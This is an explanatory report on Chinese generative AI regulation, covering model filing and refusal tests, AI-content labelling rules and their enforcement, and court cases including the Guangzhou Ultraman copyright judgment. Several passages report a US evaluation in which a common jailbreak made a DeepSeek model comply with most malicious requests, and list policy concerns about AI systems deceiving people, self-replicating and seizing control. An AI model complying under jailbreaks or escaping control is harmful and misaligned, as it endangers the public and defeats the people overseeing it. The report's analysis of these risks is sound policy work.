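Officials make up for some of this with their own tests, and they often want better scores than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 97% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has published the officials' questions, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be the main concern.

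The rules on training data are harder to enforce, because officials can test a chatbot's answers but cannot easily determine what data it was trained on. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise this, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use data that breaks the rules and hide it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also casts doubt on how fully companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly proposed loosening controls on training data and relying more on restricting outputs, with exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets.

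### After the launch

Once the chatbot is running, the company must keep its keywords and question banks up to date and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must announce a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must also reassess safety after each important update to the model, but the standard does not define "important", which is a gap when companies change their models every few weeks. Bit Wise found that the CAC also stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

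When a model runs on a phone, the provider cannot monitor conversations that never reach its servers, so the standard requires a safety module on the device. The module checks outputs against a keyword library, keeps logs and downloads new keywords when the phone goes online. The CAC counted three such phone services among the new filings of September and October 2026. Foreign companies also file. According to a 9 November headline listed in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

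Although the process is slow for a single company, the number of filed services has grown quickly. It rose from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, so providers had completed 497 filings in ten months, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The number of registered apps more than doubled over the same ten months, from 435.

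Services that skip filing risk removal from app stores as well as action by the regulator. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at Han Kun, describe an early case in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China. Local regulators have since run their own campaigns. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office took special enforcement actions in late 2025 to bring generative AI companies into compliance.

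### Refusals and harmful requests in published tests

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and were more often inaccurate.

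A refusal rate of 36% is compatible with the standard's 5% limit, because Pan and Xu chose sensitive questions and a company testing its own model doesn't have to. Their results don't isolate the effect of filing, because Chinese models also learn from already censored text from the Chinese internet, which could make them evasive or wrong without any further training. The gap between Chinese and American models persisted when the questions were in English, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the whole explanation.

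A model that refuses political questions can still comply with dangerous requests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

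The agency ran copies of the models on its own servers, so its figures don't account for any filters DeepSeek applies to its public chatbot. As an example of such filtering, one reader of Bit Wise's explainer described watching DeepSeek begin to answer a sensitive question and then delete the whole reply. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the filters, including a person who wants help with a crime. Newer versions have since replaced the models both studies tested, so the percentages may no longer hold.

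### Weapons and loss of control

The list of 31 risks does not mention chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system escaping human control, though some of the risks overlap with these dangers. A recipe for nerve gas could count as endangering someone's health or as content that other laws prohibit, and the first group of risks includes the promotion of terrorism. A company could therefore include questions about weapons in its test bank, but it could also pass without any.

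TC260-003, the 2024 document, which CSET has also translated, went a little further. It told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. Bit Wise noticed that the May 2024 draft of the national standard left out this passage, and the final version did not restore it.

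The same committee addresses these dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it issued in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also raised the possibility of AI systems that acquire resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans. The 2025 revision kept both concerns and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The framework is advisory, and a company can obtain a filing number without showing that it has followed it.

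The committee's more recent technical guidance again addresses human control, though as an ethical principle that is not part of the filing tests. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, sets out the committee's nine principles of AI ethics. One is that humans remain in control, and the guidelines list maintaining human control among their minimum requirements.

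Regulators could close part of the gap without a new law. They already see public models before launch and can block them, and Bit Wise suggests that such a licensing system could become a formidable tool for governing frontier risks. Adding a few hundred questions about weapons to the standard would be simple, though a useful test would also need to include jailbreaks, because the DeepSeek models were so easy to jailbreak. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a bank of questions cannot show what an AI agent does over several hours with access to a computer. Filing also comes too late for some of the danger, because the Interim Measures do not apply until a company offers a service to the public, and it can use a powerful model internally for months before then.

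## The labelling rules of 2025

The provisions on deep synthesis, to which Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers, introduced the two kinds of label that Chinese rules still use. The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued them in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 16 requires a provider to mark everything its service generates or edits in a way that does not affect use, and to keep logs, as the legal publisher Conventus Law explains. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label for content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. The provisions did not specify the size of the conspicuous label or the information the hidden mark should contain.

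Regulators filled in these details in March 2025 with two documents, both in force since 1 September 2025. The CAC and three other bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures), whose 14 articles set out who has to label what. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides an English version. The market regulator and the national standards body published the technical details in *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), or GB 45438-2025.

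The labelling standard is mandatory, unlike the safety standard that companies use for filing. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article with a full translation, describes mandatory standards as having almost the authority of law. Compliance staff may rely on them more than on the law because they specify exactly what to build.

### What the labels look like

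An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. Providers have to add one only where content might confuse or mislead the public. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study by the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the rules never clearly define such content. The standard's list of typical cases is so broad that few providers could claim to be exempt. It includes chatbots, writing tools, voice cloning, face swapping, and generators of images, music and video.

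| Content | Form of explicit label | Position | Minimum size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" mark | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but it must be legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but speech must be at normal speed |
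| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; optional later | Letters 5% as high as the shortest side, for two seconds |

A label in words must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, together with "generated" or "synthesised". On a video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. An audio label can be a rhythm, short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Listeners then don't have to hear a spoken announcement before every short clip, but only those who have learned the rhythm will know what it means.

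A chatbot can display a permanent notice next to the conversation or at the top or bottom of the screen instead of labelling each answer. Because that notice isn't included when users download, copy or export content, a provider that offers those functions must put an explicit label in the resulting file.

An implicit label is a record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that also includes, for example, which camera took a photo. The provider must add one to every file of AI-generated content, whether or not anyone could mistake it for real. The Labelling Measures encourage but don't require watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself. In questions and answers published with the measures, a CAC official explained that watermarks, and hidden marks within text, were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

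### One video, from provider to platform

Suppose a man uploads a photo of Ms Li, the dentist, to a video generator and asks for a ten-second clip of police leading her out of her clinic. If the provider's filters miss the request, the exported clip must show a label in the corner for at least the first two seconds. The other eight seconds can be unmarked, so anyone who trims the opening gets a clip with no explicit label.

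The provider also adds a metadata field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). When the man posts the clip on a video platform, the platform updates the field.

| Entry | When the provider exports the clip | After the platform publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, for AI-generated | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Provider's name or code | Unchanged |
| ProduceID | Provider's number for the clip | Unchanged |
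| ContentPropagator | Same as ContentProducer | Platform's name or code |
| PropagateID | Same as ProduceID | Platform's number for the clip |

Two reserved entries, one for the provider and one for the platform, can hold security data such as a digital signature.

Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires the platform to check the metadata of whatever users upload. If the metadata contains the provider's record, the platform tells viewers in a notice beside the video that it is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that he used AI, the platform tells viewers only that the video may be AI-generated, and records a 2 instead of a 1. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects the label in the opening frame or other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content and records a 3. If it detects nothing, the video appears without a notice.

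These categories depend more on the type of evidence than on its strength. When an uploader admits using AI, the platform labels the content as something that "may be" AI-generated, presumably because it cannot verify the admission.

It is less clear how hard a platform has to look for traces. OCPL reads Article 6 as a duty to actively detect unlabelled AI content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, says in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the rules do not make detection mandatory, because many platforms lack the ability. He adds that, to save costs, the metadata under the rules records only the last platform that carried the file. If someone reposts Li's clip from one platform to another, investigators can still identify the provider and the second platform from the metadata, but not the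 first platform.

A label doesn't make the clip lawful, but it makes Li's patients less likely to believe what they see.

### Files without an explicit label

Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it. An advertising agency, for example, may want footage without a caption in the corner. The provider must first make clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. It must also keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the file. The exemption applies only to the explicit label, so the metadata must stay. According to the CAC's official, the user must declare and label the content before publishing it.

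OCPL found that ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, handles unmarked output differently across its products. Dramart, its service for short AI videos, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the unmarked option. Dreamina, its image and video generator, puts a visible watermark on free users' content and offers unmarked files to paying users. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers overseas, leaves the mark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

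Article 9 doesn't prohibit charging for unmarked files, but a fee doesn't prevent misuse. The safeguard is the log of who received them, and its six-month retention period is fairly short. If an unmarked clip of Li began to circulate in the seventh month, the provider might already have deleted that record.

### Enforcement

The Labelling Measures contain no penalties. The CAC classes them as a "normative document", which ranks below a ministry rule such as the Interim Measures and cannot create penalties under Chinese law. Article 13 instead refers regulators to other laws and rules. In Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), experts and observers complain that the penalties are still unclear. A missing label can also count against a provider in court, as it did in the Guangzhou Ultraman judgment.

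Regulators were pressing companies about labels before the rules took effect. A campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2025, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts by June, according to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*. During the campaign, Shanghai officials pushed more than 400 companies to comply with labelling requirements. When the rules came into force that September, WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and RedNote introduced labels, according to Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material*. WeChat told users to label their own AI content and not to remove or hide labels.

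According to Yonnex Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026), the first large action disclosed under the new rules came in February 2026. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that 13,421 accounts were penalised and more than 543,000 items removed. The content included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures, so many of these posts would have been unlawful even with a label.

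In April the CAC turned to providers and acted against three ByteDance services, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that authorities summoned the services, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. The CAC did not give details of those penalties.

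Two days later the CAC began another campaign against AI misuse. Its first phase dealt with 26,000 accounts and removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). By 2 September, the second phase had dealt with another 49,000 accounts, 5.61 million pieces of content and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals also cover violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so they do not show how many labelling violations the regulators found.

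For short videos, regulators have gone beyond the 2025 rules. Uploaders must now choose one of six tags before publishing, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). One is for AI-generated content, and others cover fiction, marketing, reposts and personal opinion. Someone who filmed a real event can choose "no label required". The CAC first tested the system on 12 platforms and told platforms to review older videos in batches, according to 中国日报网's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026). The major platforms had the system in place by 14 June and refuse to distribute AI videos without a proper label, according to Zhang Xiaowen's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary for a state news site. Since September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a popular type of very short serial, has also needed a notice, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規*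 (2026).

A compulsory tag makes it harder for people to claim they forgot to label something, but it does little to stop someone willing to choose "no label required" for a fake.

### How much AI content carries a label

According to official figures given by Yu, providers including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie labelled more than 150 billion pieces of generated content in the first four months, or over a billion a day. They also supplied users with more than a billion labelled files, and the major platforms added notices to over 220 million posts.

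Yu does not say how much AI content went unlabelled, so none of these figures is a compliance rate. The 150 billion includes text, so a large share may be ordinary chatbot answers, which users already know come from a machine. The 220 million notices, just under two million a day, matter more because they reach people who might otherwise be fooled. According to OCPL, people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, but nobody knows how many are AI-generated, so the comparison doesn't show how many the platforms miss.

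Independent checks have been small, but they all found gaps in labelling. A ChinaTalk researcher came across many unlabelled AI videos on RedNote in February 2026. OCPL still found clear examples there and on WeChat's video channels in early June, after the new campaign had begun. These checks are too limited to estimate a national rate, and they came just before the compulsory tags. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audited four platforms under EU law and found that 58% of the AI content in its sample carried a label or other visual disclosure. A similar audit of Douyin or RedNote would be more informative than further counts of labelled outputs.

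There is some evidence that people notice the labels. In a survey by the standards committee's secretariat one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly seen more labels, and 60% said the labels helped them recognise AI content. Xinhua cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University who found that users had become nearly 40% more sceptical of unfamiliar content. The researchers reported that tracing responsibility in one investigation of AI-generated fake news took 12 hours, down from an average of 72. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case and depends on the metadata surviving.

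### Stripped metadata and possible remedies

The metadata is often lost. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and OCPL notes that converting the format, exporting from editing software or uploading to another platform can also erase it. People often do this by accident, but some do it deliberately, and Xinhua's reporters found removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan (about US$1.40) and customised services for thousands. According to OCPL, some AI companies offer watermark removal features that erase their own explicit labels.

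Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools to do so. Regulators can use this rule to pursue sellers of these tools on Chinese shopping sites, but free removal software is also available on GitHub, a code-sharing site based in the United States.

The standard reserves a metadata entry for a digital signature to help detect tampering. The provider computes a short code from the metadata and signs it, so if someone later changes the metadata, it no longer matches the signature. This would reveal that someone had replaced the provider's name with a competitor's. It could also help detect a forged AI label on genuine footage, which a politician or company might want to pass off as fake. But the signature doesn't help if someone deletes the whole record, because there is nothing left to check.

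A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the image. Yu acknowledges that the industry considers watermarks more robust, and says regulators chose metadata because small and medium-sized websites could manage it. The CAC now plans to develop watermarks further and to get platforms to recognise each other's implicit labels. But strong compression can damage a watermark, and a determined person can remove it by running the image through another AI model that redraws it almost unchanged without the hidden signal.

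In *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026), Li Wenlong, a law professor at Zhejiang University, notes that regulators currently tend to combine metadata and watermarks. Li argues for cooperation between platforms and across borders. This would help with the many files that lose their labels through ordinary reposting. It would do little to stop a fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer and never adds a label.

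For such content, platforms have to rely on software that guesses from the content itself whether AI was involved. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real photo. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from models they have not seen before. China has a non-binding guide to detection but no measurable standard for how well a platform must detect AI content. Detectors also flag human work by mistake. Digital artists complain so often about "may contain AI" notices on their own work that some livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

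### A writer wrongly accused of using AI

The Beijing Internet Court decided a case of this kind and published it on 10 September 2025 among its typical cases on AI. A user surnamed Tang had posted a little over 200 characters of advice on an online platform. Tang wrote that a job won't earn you much money but can give you a new perspective, and suggested learning to drive during a long holiday, before full-time work leaves no time. The platform decided that the post contained unlabelled AI content, hid it, and barred Tang from posting for a day.

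Tang complained to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract, insisting that no AI was involved. Tang asked only that the platform reverse both measures and delete the violation from its records.

The court accepted that the platform could check for AI content and act on it. The platform's announcement requiring users to declare such content was part of the service agreement, and the court held that users should label AI content honestly. The remaining questions were whether Tang had used AI and who had to prove it.

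The court said that the user should normally provide initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, originals or source files. But Tang had typed a short answer straight into the platform, and people don't keep drafts of short answers, so the court considered it unreasonable to demand evidence that could not exist. The platform controlled the detection software and had judged the result, so it had to prove its finding or at least give a reasonable explanation.

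The platform could do neither. It submitted the filing information for its algorithm, but the court could not establish that this was related to the dispute. A human reviewer had also checked the post for the platform, accepting writing as human only if it showed very obvious human emotion. The court found this standard unscientific and unpersuasive, which seems right, since many people write about driving lessons without expressing much emotion.

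The court held that the platform had breached the contract by penalising Tang without a factual basis. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands.

The court decided the case on contract grounds, and the platform had acted before the Labelling Measures took effect. The measures give users no procedure for contesting a "suspected" notice, so a contract claim like Tang's may be the most practical option. Such a claim is easiest for someone who wrote a short text on the spot. A court would still expect a novelist or illustrator to produce drafts or source files. The court also asked the platform only for a "moderate" explanation and did not specify how accurate its software had to be. Adding a notice does less harm than hiding a post and suspending the account, so a court might accept weaker evidence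 for a notice.

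## The Guangzhou Ultraman judgment

On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for copyright infringement because its AI website generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It was possibly the first court anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for such infringement, according to the note published with an English translation of the judgment (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024). It was also the first court to interpret the Interim Measures, according to *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* by the law firm KWM.

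The copyright owner, Tsuburaya Productions, had given a Shanghai company, SCLA, an exclusive licence for China that included the right to sue infringers. The court withheld the defendant's name and called its website "Tab". Tab offered a chatbot and an image generator. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that the site connected to another company's model through an API.

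In late December 2023, SCLA found that Tab generated images of Ultraman when users asked for them. Wu Nan, a Nihon University researcher who analyses the judgment in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (2025), lists three of the prompts, which asked for Ultraman, Ultraman with long hair, and Ultraman as an illustration. Each produced a picture that the user could download.

SCLA asked the court to make Tab stop generating the images, delete the Ultraman material from its training data, and pay 300,000 yuan (about US$42,000). Tab replied that the model belonged to someone else, that it had stopped generating the images when it received the complaint, and that SCLA had not proved Tab's profit or its own loss. The court took one month and three days to decide.

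### Copying and adapting

To establish copying, Chinese courts ask whether the defendant could have had access to the original and whether the two works are substantially similar. Ultraman is famous in China, and anyone can watch the series on major video sites such as iQiyi, so the Guangzhou court presumed access when Tab offered no evidence against it.

Wu Nan points out that the court did not make clear whose access mattered. Tab had not trained the model, so its own access to Ultraman does not explain the pictures. The developer's access would, but the developer was not a party to the case. Wu Nan also worries that the presumption of access could make almost any resemblance an infringement, since nearly every published image is online. A user who refined a prompt many times and arrived at a similar character by accident might then be unable to show that it was a coincidence.

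On similarity, the court compared ten generated images with a version of the character called Ultraman Tiga, feature by feature.

| Images | What they showed | Right infringed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A silver body with coloured stripes, egg-shaped eyes and V-shaped chest armour, all very close to the original | Reproduction |
| 4–6 | The same chest armour, drawn in the style of an illustration | Adaptation |
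| 7–10 | Typical Ultraman features combined with someone else's cartoon characters | Adaptation |

The court did not fully justify its finding that images 4 to 10 were adaptations. Chinese law defines adaptation as changing a work to create a new, original one, so the images can only be adaptations if they are original works. It is disputed whether an AI-generated image can be an original work. In *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, Jiang and Wu (2024) criticise the court for not addressing this question.

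SCLA also claimed that Tab had infringed its right to make the work available to the public online. The court declined to decide this because it had already found that the same conduct infringed the other two rights. KWM, Bird & Bird and Wu Nan all say the court left the point open, though some commentators report that SCLA won on it too. The court therefore based its finding of infringement only on the making of the pictures, so it matters who made them.

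### Tab as a provider

Tab argued that it was not responsible for another company's model. The court rejected this argument, citing Article 22 of the Interim Measures, which defines providers to include companies that offer generative AI services through an API. The court applied that phrase to Tab, which used the other company's model through an API, though the phrase could be read as describing the company that supplies the API.

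But Article 22 only defines who has duties to regulators. Who has copied a picture is a question for copyright law, and the court gave little explanation for moving from one to the other.

### The three failings

The court considered fault only when deciding damages. It noted that people can use generative AI for lawful and unlawful purposes, then asked whether Tab had taken reasonable care. It found three failings, each tied to the Interim Measures.

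Tab had no complaints channel, which Article 15 requires, so copyright holders could not easily report problems. It had not warned users against infringing other people's rights, an obligation the court derived from the Article 4 duty to respect intellectual property. The site had no relevant user agreement, according to *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* (Foerg, 2024). Tab also had not prominently labelled its images as AI-generated, which Article 12 and the deep synthesis provisions require.

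These failings made Tab liable for damages, but it paid only 10,000 yuan, including SCLA's reasonable expenses. The court could not establish SCLA's loss or Tab's profit from the evidence, so it set the amount itself. It counted Ultraman's fame and the cost of collecting evidence in SCLA's favour. The damages were lower because Tab had introduced filters once SCLA sued, and because the pictures had limited reach, as only paying members could generate them. The two sides split the court fees of 2,900 yuan almost equally, and SCLA probably spent more on the case than it recovered.

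The security requirements that the standards committee published later that month address similar issues. *China: First AI output copyright infringement case* (Linklaters, 2024) lists the requirements for providers, including a person responsible for intellectual property, a channel for intellectual property complaints, and a user agreement that explains the risks of using generated content. A company that follows them would avoid at least two of Tab's three failings.

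### What Tab had to stop

After receiving the court papers, Tab blocked the word "Ultraman" and any longer term containing it. At trial, users could still generate the character by typing "Tiga" alone. The court therefore ordered Tab to take further technical measures, such as keyword filtering, so that the service would not generate images substantially similar to the Ultraman works when users enter Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way.

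Lawyers interpret this standard differently. KWM takes it to cover any Ultraman-related prompt. Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024) keeps the word "normally", which suggests that Tab would not be in breach if someone used an elaborate trick to get a picture. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* adds that users must still be able to use the words themselves. Under HFG's interpretation, Tab would go too far if it refused every prompt containing "Ultraman", and would instead have to make sure that the result looked different.

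A keyword filter is the cheapest measure, but Tab's first attempt shows its weakness. The filter would need to list the names of the many Ultraman characters, including Tiga and Dyna, in several languages, along with nicknames and common misspellings. It would still miss a request for a silver giant with egg-shaped eyes and striped chest armour. The order may not cover such a request, because the user never mentions Ultraman.

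Tab could also check each picture before showing it. Video platforms already compare digital fingerprints of uploads with a database of protected works. Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor who criticises the judgment in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, doubts that this would work as well for generated images, because each one is new and has no exact match. Tab would need software that recognises the character in any pose or style. It would also have to decide how much resemblance to allow, and a strict limit would block unrelated silver robots.

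The most thorough remedy is to change the model so that it can no longer draw Ultraman, which only someone with access to the model can do. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of American copyright law, notes that removing a single concept from a model is still a research problem and can make the model worse at other things. The Guangzhou court based its order partly on Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which mentions further training as a way to correct illegal output. But the court did not require Tab to retrain anything, and effective filters on prompts and pictures would be enough.

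The court refused to order the deletion of training data because Tab had not trained the model and had no such data to delete. Deletion would have had little effect anyway, because a trained model does not use its training images to generate new ones. It would matter only if someone trained the model again. SCLA had not sued the developer, and the court did not discuss the developer's liability. The same model could therefore still generate images of Ultraman for other websites, and SCLA would have to pursue them one at a time.

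### Did Tab or its user make the copy?

Xiong Qi argues that the user did the copying. Tab stored no Ultraman pictures, could not predict what the model would draw, and showed the result only to the person who had asked for it. If anyone published the picture, it was the user. Xiong Qi compares such a service to a search engine and would apply the notice-and-takedown rule. A provider would be liable without notice only if it had steered users towards infringing prompts, for example by suggesting them. In a May 2024 commentary on LexBlog, a practitioner also doubts that Tab did any copying itself, but puts more of the blame on the developer, who had probably introduced Ultraman to the model during training.

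The comparison with a search engine works less well for these prompts. A search engine leads users to a picture that someone else has put online, whereas Tab's service produced a new one. A user who types "generate Ultraman" also contributes only a name, while the eyes, stripes and armour all come from the model.

Wu Nan would hold the provider responsible because it controls the service and profits from it. He borrows the test from a 1988 decision of Japan's Supreme Court, which treated a bar as the performer of songs that its customers sang on a karaoke machine. Tab charged for membership, and its filters partly worked, which Wu Nan takes as evidence of control. They also failed on "Tiga", so the control was incomplete. He also argues that nobody can sue an AI model, and that if the companies that offer models to the public were not liable, copyright holders would find most infringements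 too expensive to pursue.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which deals with American law, treats the answer as depending on who chose to infringe, which may be the user, the provider or both. In one of its examples, a user types "frozen 3 screenplay" into a service trained on thousands of Hollywood screenplays, and a court might treat both the user and the provider as direct infringers. The Ultraman prompts look similar, since the user picked the character and the service supplied the drawing. The Guangzhou court never had to consider users, however, because the pictures in evidence came from SCLA's own tests.

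Its answer also fits poorly with a Beijing Internet Court ruling from three months earlier, in November 2023. That court held that copyright could protect an AI-generated picture and that the copyright belonged to the user, who had carefully adjusted the settings. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, explains that Chinese courts reached this position by comparing AI with a camera. He warns that the comparison would move direct liability from whoever executes an image to whoever conceives it. If the user is the author of an original picture, it is hard to see why the provider should be treated as the one who copied when a picture is not original.

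The two rulings are compatible if responsibility depends on how much the user decided. The Beijing user made many choices, while the prompts in Guangzhou left nearly everything to the model. But the Guangzhou court did not give this explanation, and other courts have not simply followed its ruling. Later in 2024, in a case about the same character, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a platform as only a contributory infringer, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

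The choice between these views mainly affected whether Tab owed damages. Under the notice rule, Tab would still have had to block the pictures once it knew of them. But it might have owed no damages, because it seems to have received no notice before the lawsuit and then acted quickly, if imperfectly.

### Would a label or a warning have helped?

The three failings show that Tab was careless. It is much less clear that they caused the harm.

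The missing complaints channel is the omission most likely to have made a difference. With one, a copyright holder could have had the pictures blocked without suing, which would have prevented later copies. In this case the difference was probably small, since SCLA discovered the pictures in late December and filed its claim around 5 January. A warning might have deterred a few users who didn't know that Ultraman was protected, but SCLA typed the prompts in evidence itself and already knew this.

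The labelling requirement is the hardest to connect to the harm, because a picture of Ultraman marked "AI-generated" copies the character just as much as an unmarked one. The court argued that labels also protect copyright holders, who can see that a picture came from an AI service and choose a more effective response. That may help them trace an infringement, but it doesn't prevent one.

Jiang and Wu argue that the court, by concentrating on the duty of care, shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant and avoided problems of evidence that have troubled European and American courts. Wu Nan would go further and presume causation whenever a provider has neglected its duties, because an outsider can rarely tell how much of an output came from the prompt and how much from the model. That difficulty is a good reason to make the provider explain how its system works, but a weaker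 reason to make it pay damages over a missing label, since a label clearly would not have changed what the model drew.

Xiong Qi objects to using the Interim Measures in this way. He argues that they cannot directly support a copyright claim between two companies, because they derive from public laws on cybersecurity and data, which protect national security and the public interest. Wu Nan replies, in effect, that courts need some objective standard of care, and that companies benefit from one they can read in advance.

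Both have a point, and much depends on the particular rule. A regulatory duty is a better guide to fault if it exists partly to protect people like the claimant. The duty to respect intellectual property clearly does, and so does the duty to provide a public complaints channel. The labelling duty exists mainly to stop people from being misled, and the court had to extend it beyond that purpose to protect SCLA.

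Oddly, a provider with a complaint form, a line in its user agreement and a label on every picture could produce the same ten images and still have a good argument that it owes no damages. Those steps cost little, but none of them stops a model from drawing Ultraman. A filter for famous characters, added before launch, would have prevented the copies, but its absence was not among the three failings.

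### Who should do the filtering?

Tab couldn't change the model, but every prompt and picture passed through its website, so it could check both. It could also choose a different supplier or require better safeguards in its contract. These steps seem a fair burden for a single well-known character. Xiong Qi worries that a general duty to screen for every protected work would push small companies to block too much or leave the market, because start-ups, unlike large platforms, can't afford advanced filters and licences from copyright holders.

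The Guangzhou order covered one set of works that a lawsuit had already identified, so it did not impose such a duty. Xiong Qi himself accepts that providers should act once a particular prompt reliably produces infringing content, and he would include changes to the model among the necessary measures. That is more than the court asked of Tab, and a company in Tab's position could comply only through its supplier. The duty would make more sense for the developer, whose correction would reach every website that uses the model.

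### A young industry

The court reasoned that generative AI was at an early stage, so courts should not overburden providers, who should instead take "reasonable and affordable" precautions. It also hoped to contribute to a Chinese system of AI governance that balances innovation with protection. The small award and the three inexpensive duties fit this aim.

Some thought even this was too much. Zhou Chengxiong, a policy researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Global Times that the ruling could make AI companies hesitate to invest and widen China's gap with its leading competitors (*China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, 2024). The fast-rising number of filed services shows little sign of this, although more lenient rulings elsewhere may have helped.

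Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, supports low awards for a different reason, which would still apply to a mature industry. Writing mainly about personality rights, he argues that damages should be modest because a provider's fault is usually negligence and each output reaches few people. This reasoning fits a picture that one member downloads, but it is less convincing when a service produces the same character for thousands of members, because the harm adds up across outputs. An award of 10,000 yuan also gives a large provider almost no financial reason to install a filter before someone sues.

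## The Hangzhou Ultraman and Shanghai Medusa cases

Tab's users only had to type Ultraman's name, because the model behind the website could already draw him. In two later cases, users trained a model to draw a character by uploading pictures of it, then shared the trained model with the platform's other users. The Hangzhou courts ordered the platform to pay damages, while the Shanghai courts held only the user liable.

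### How a few pictures can teach a model a character

An image model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called weights. Changing all of them to teach the model one new character would take a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the weights' effect. People also call the resulting add-on "a LoRA".

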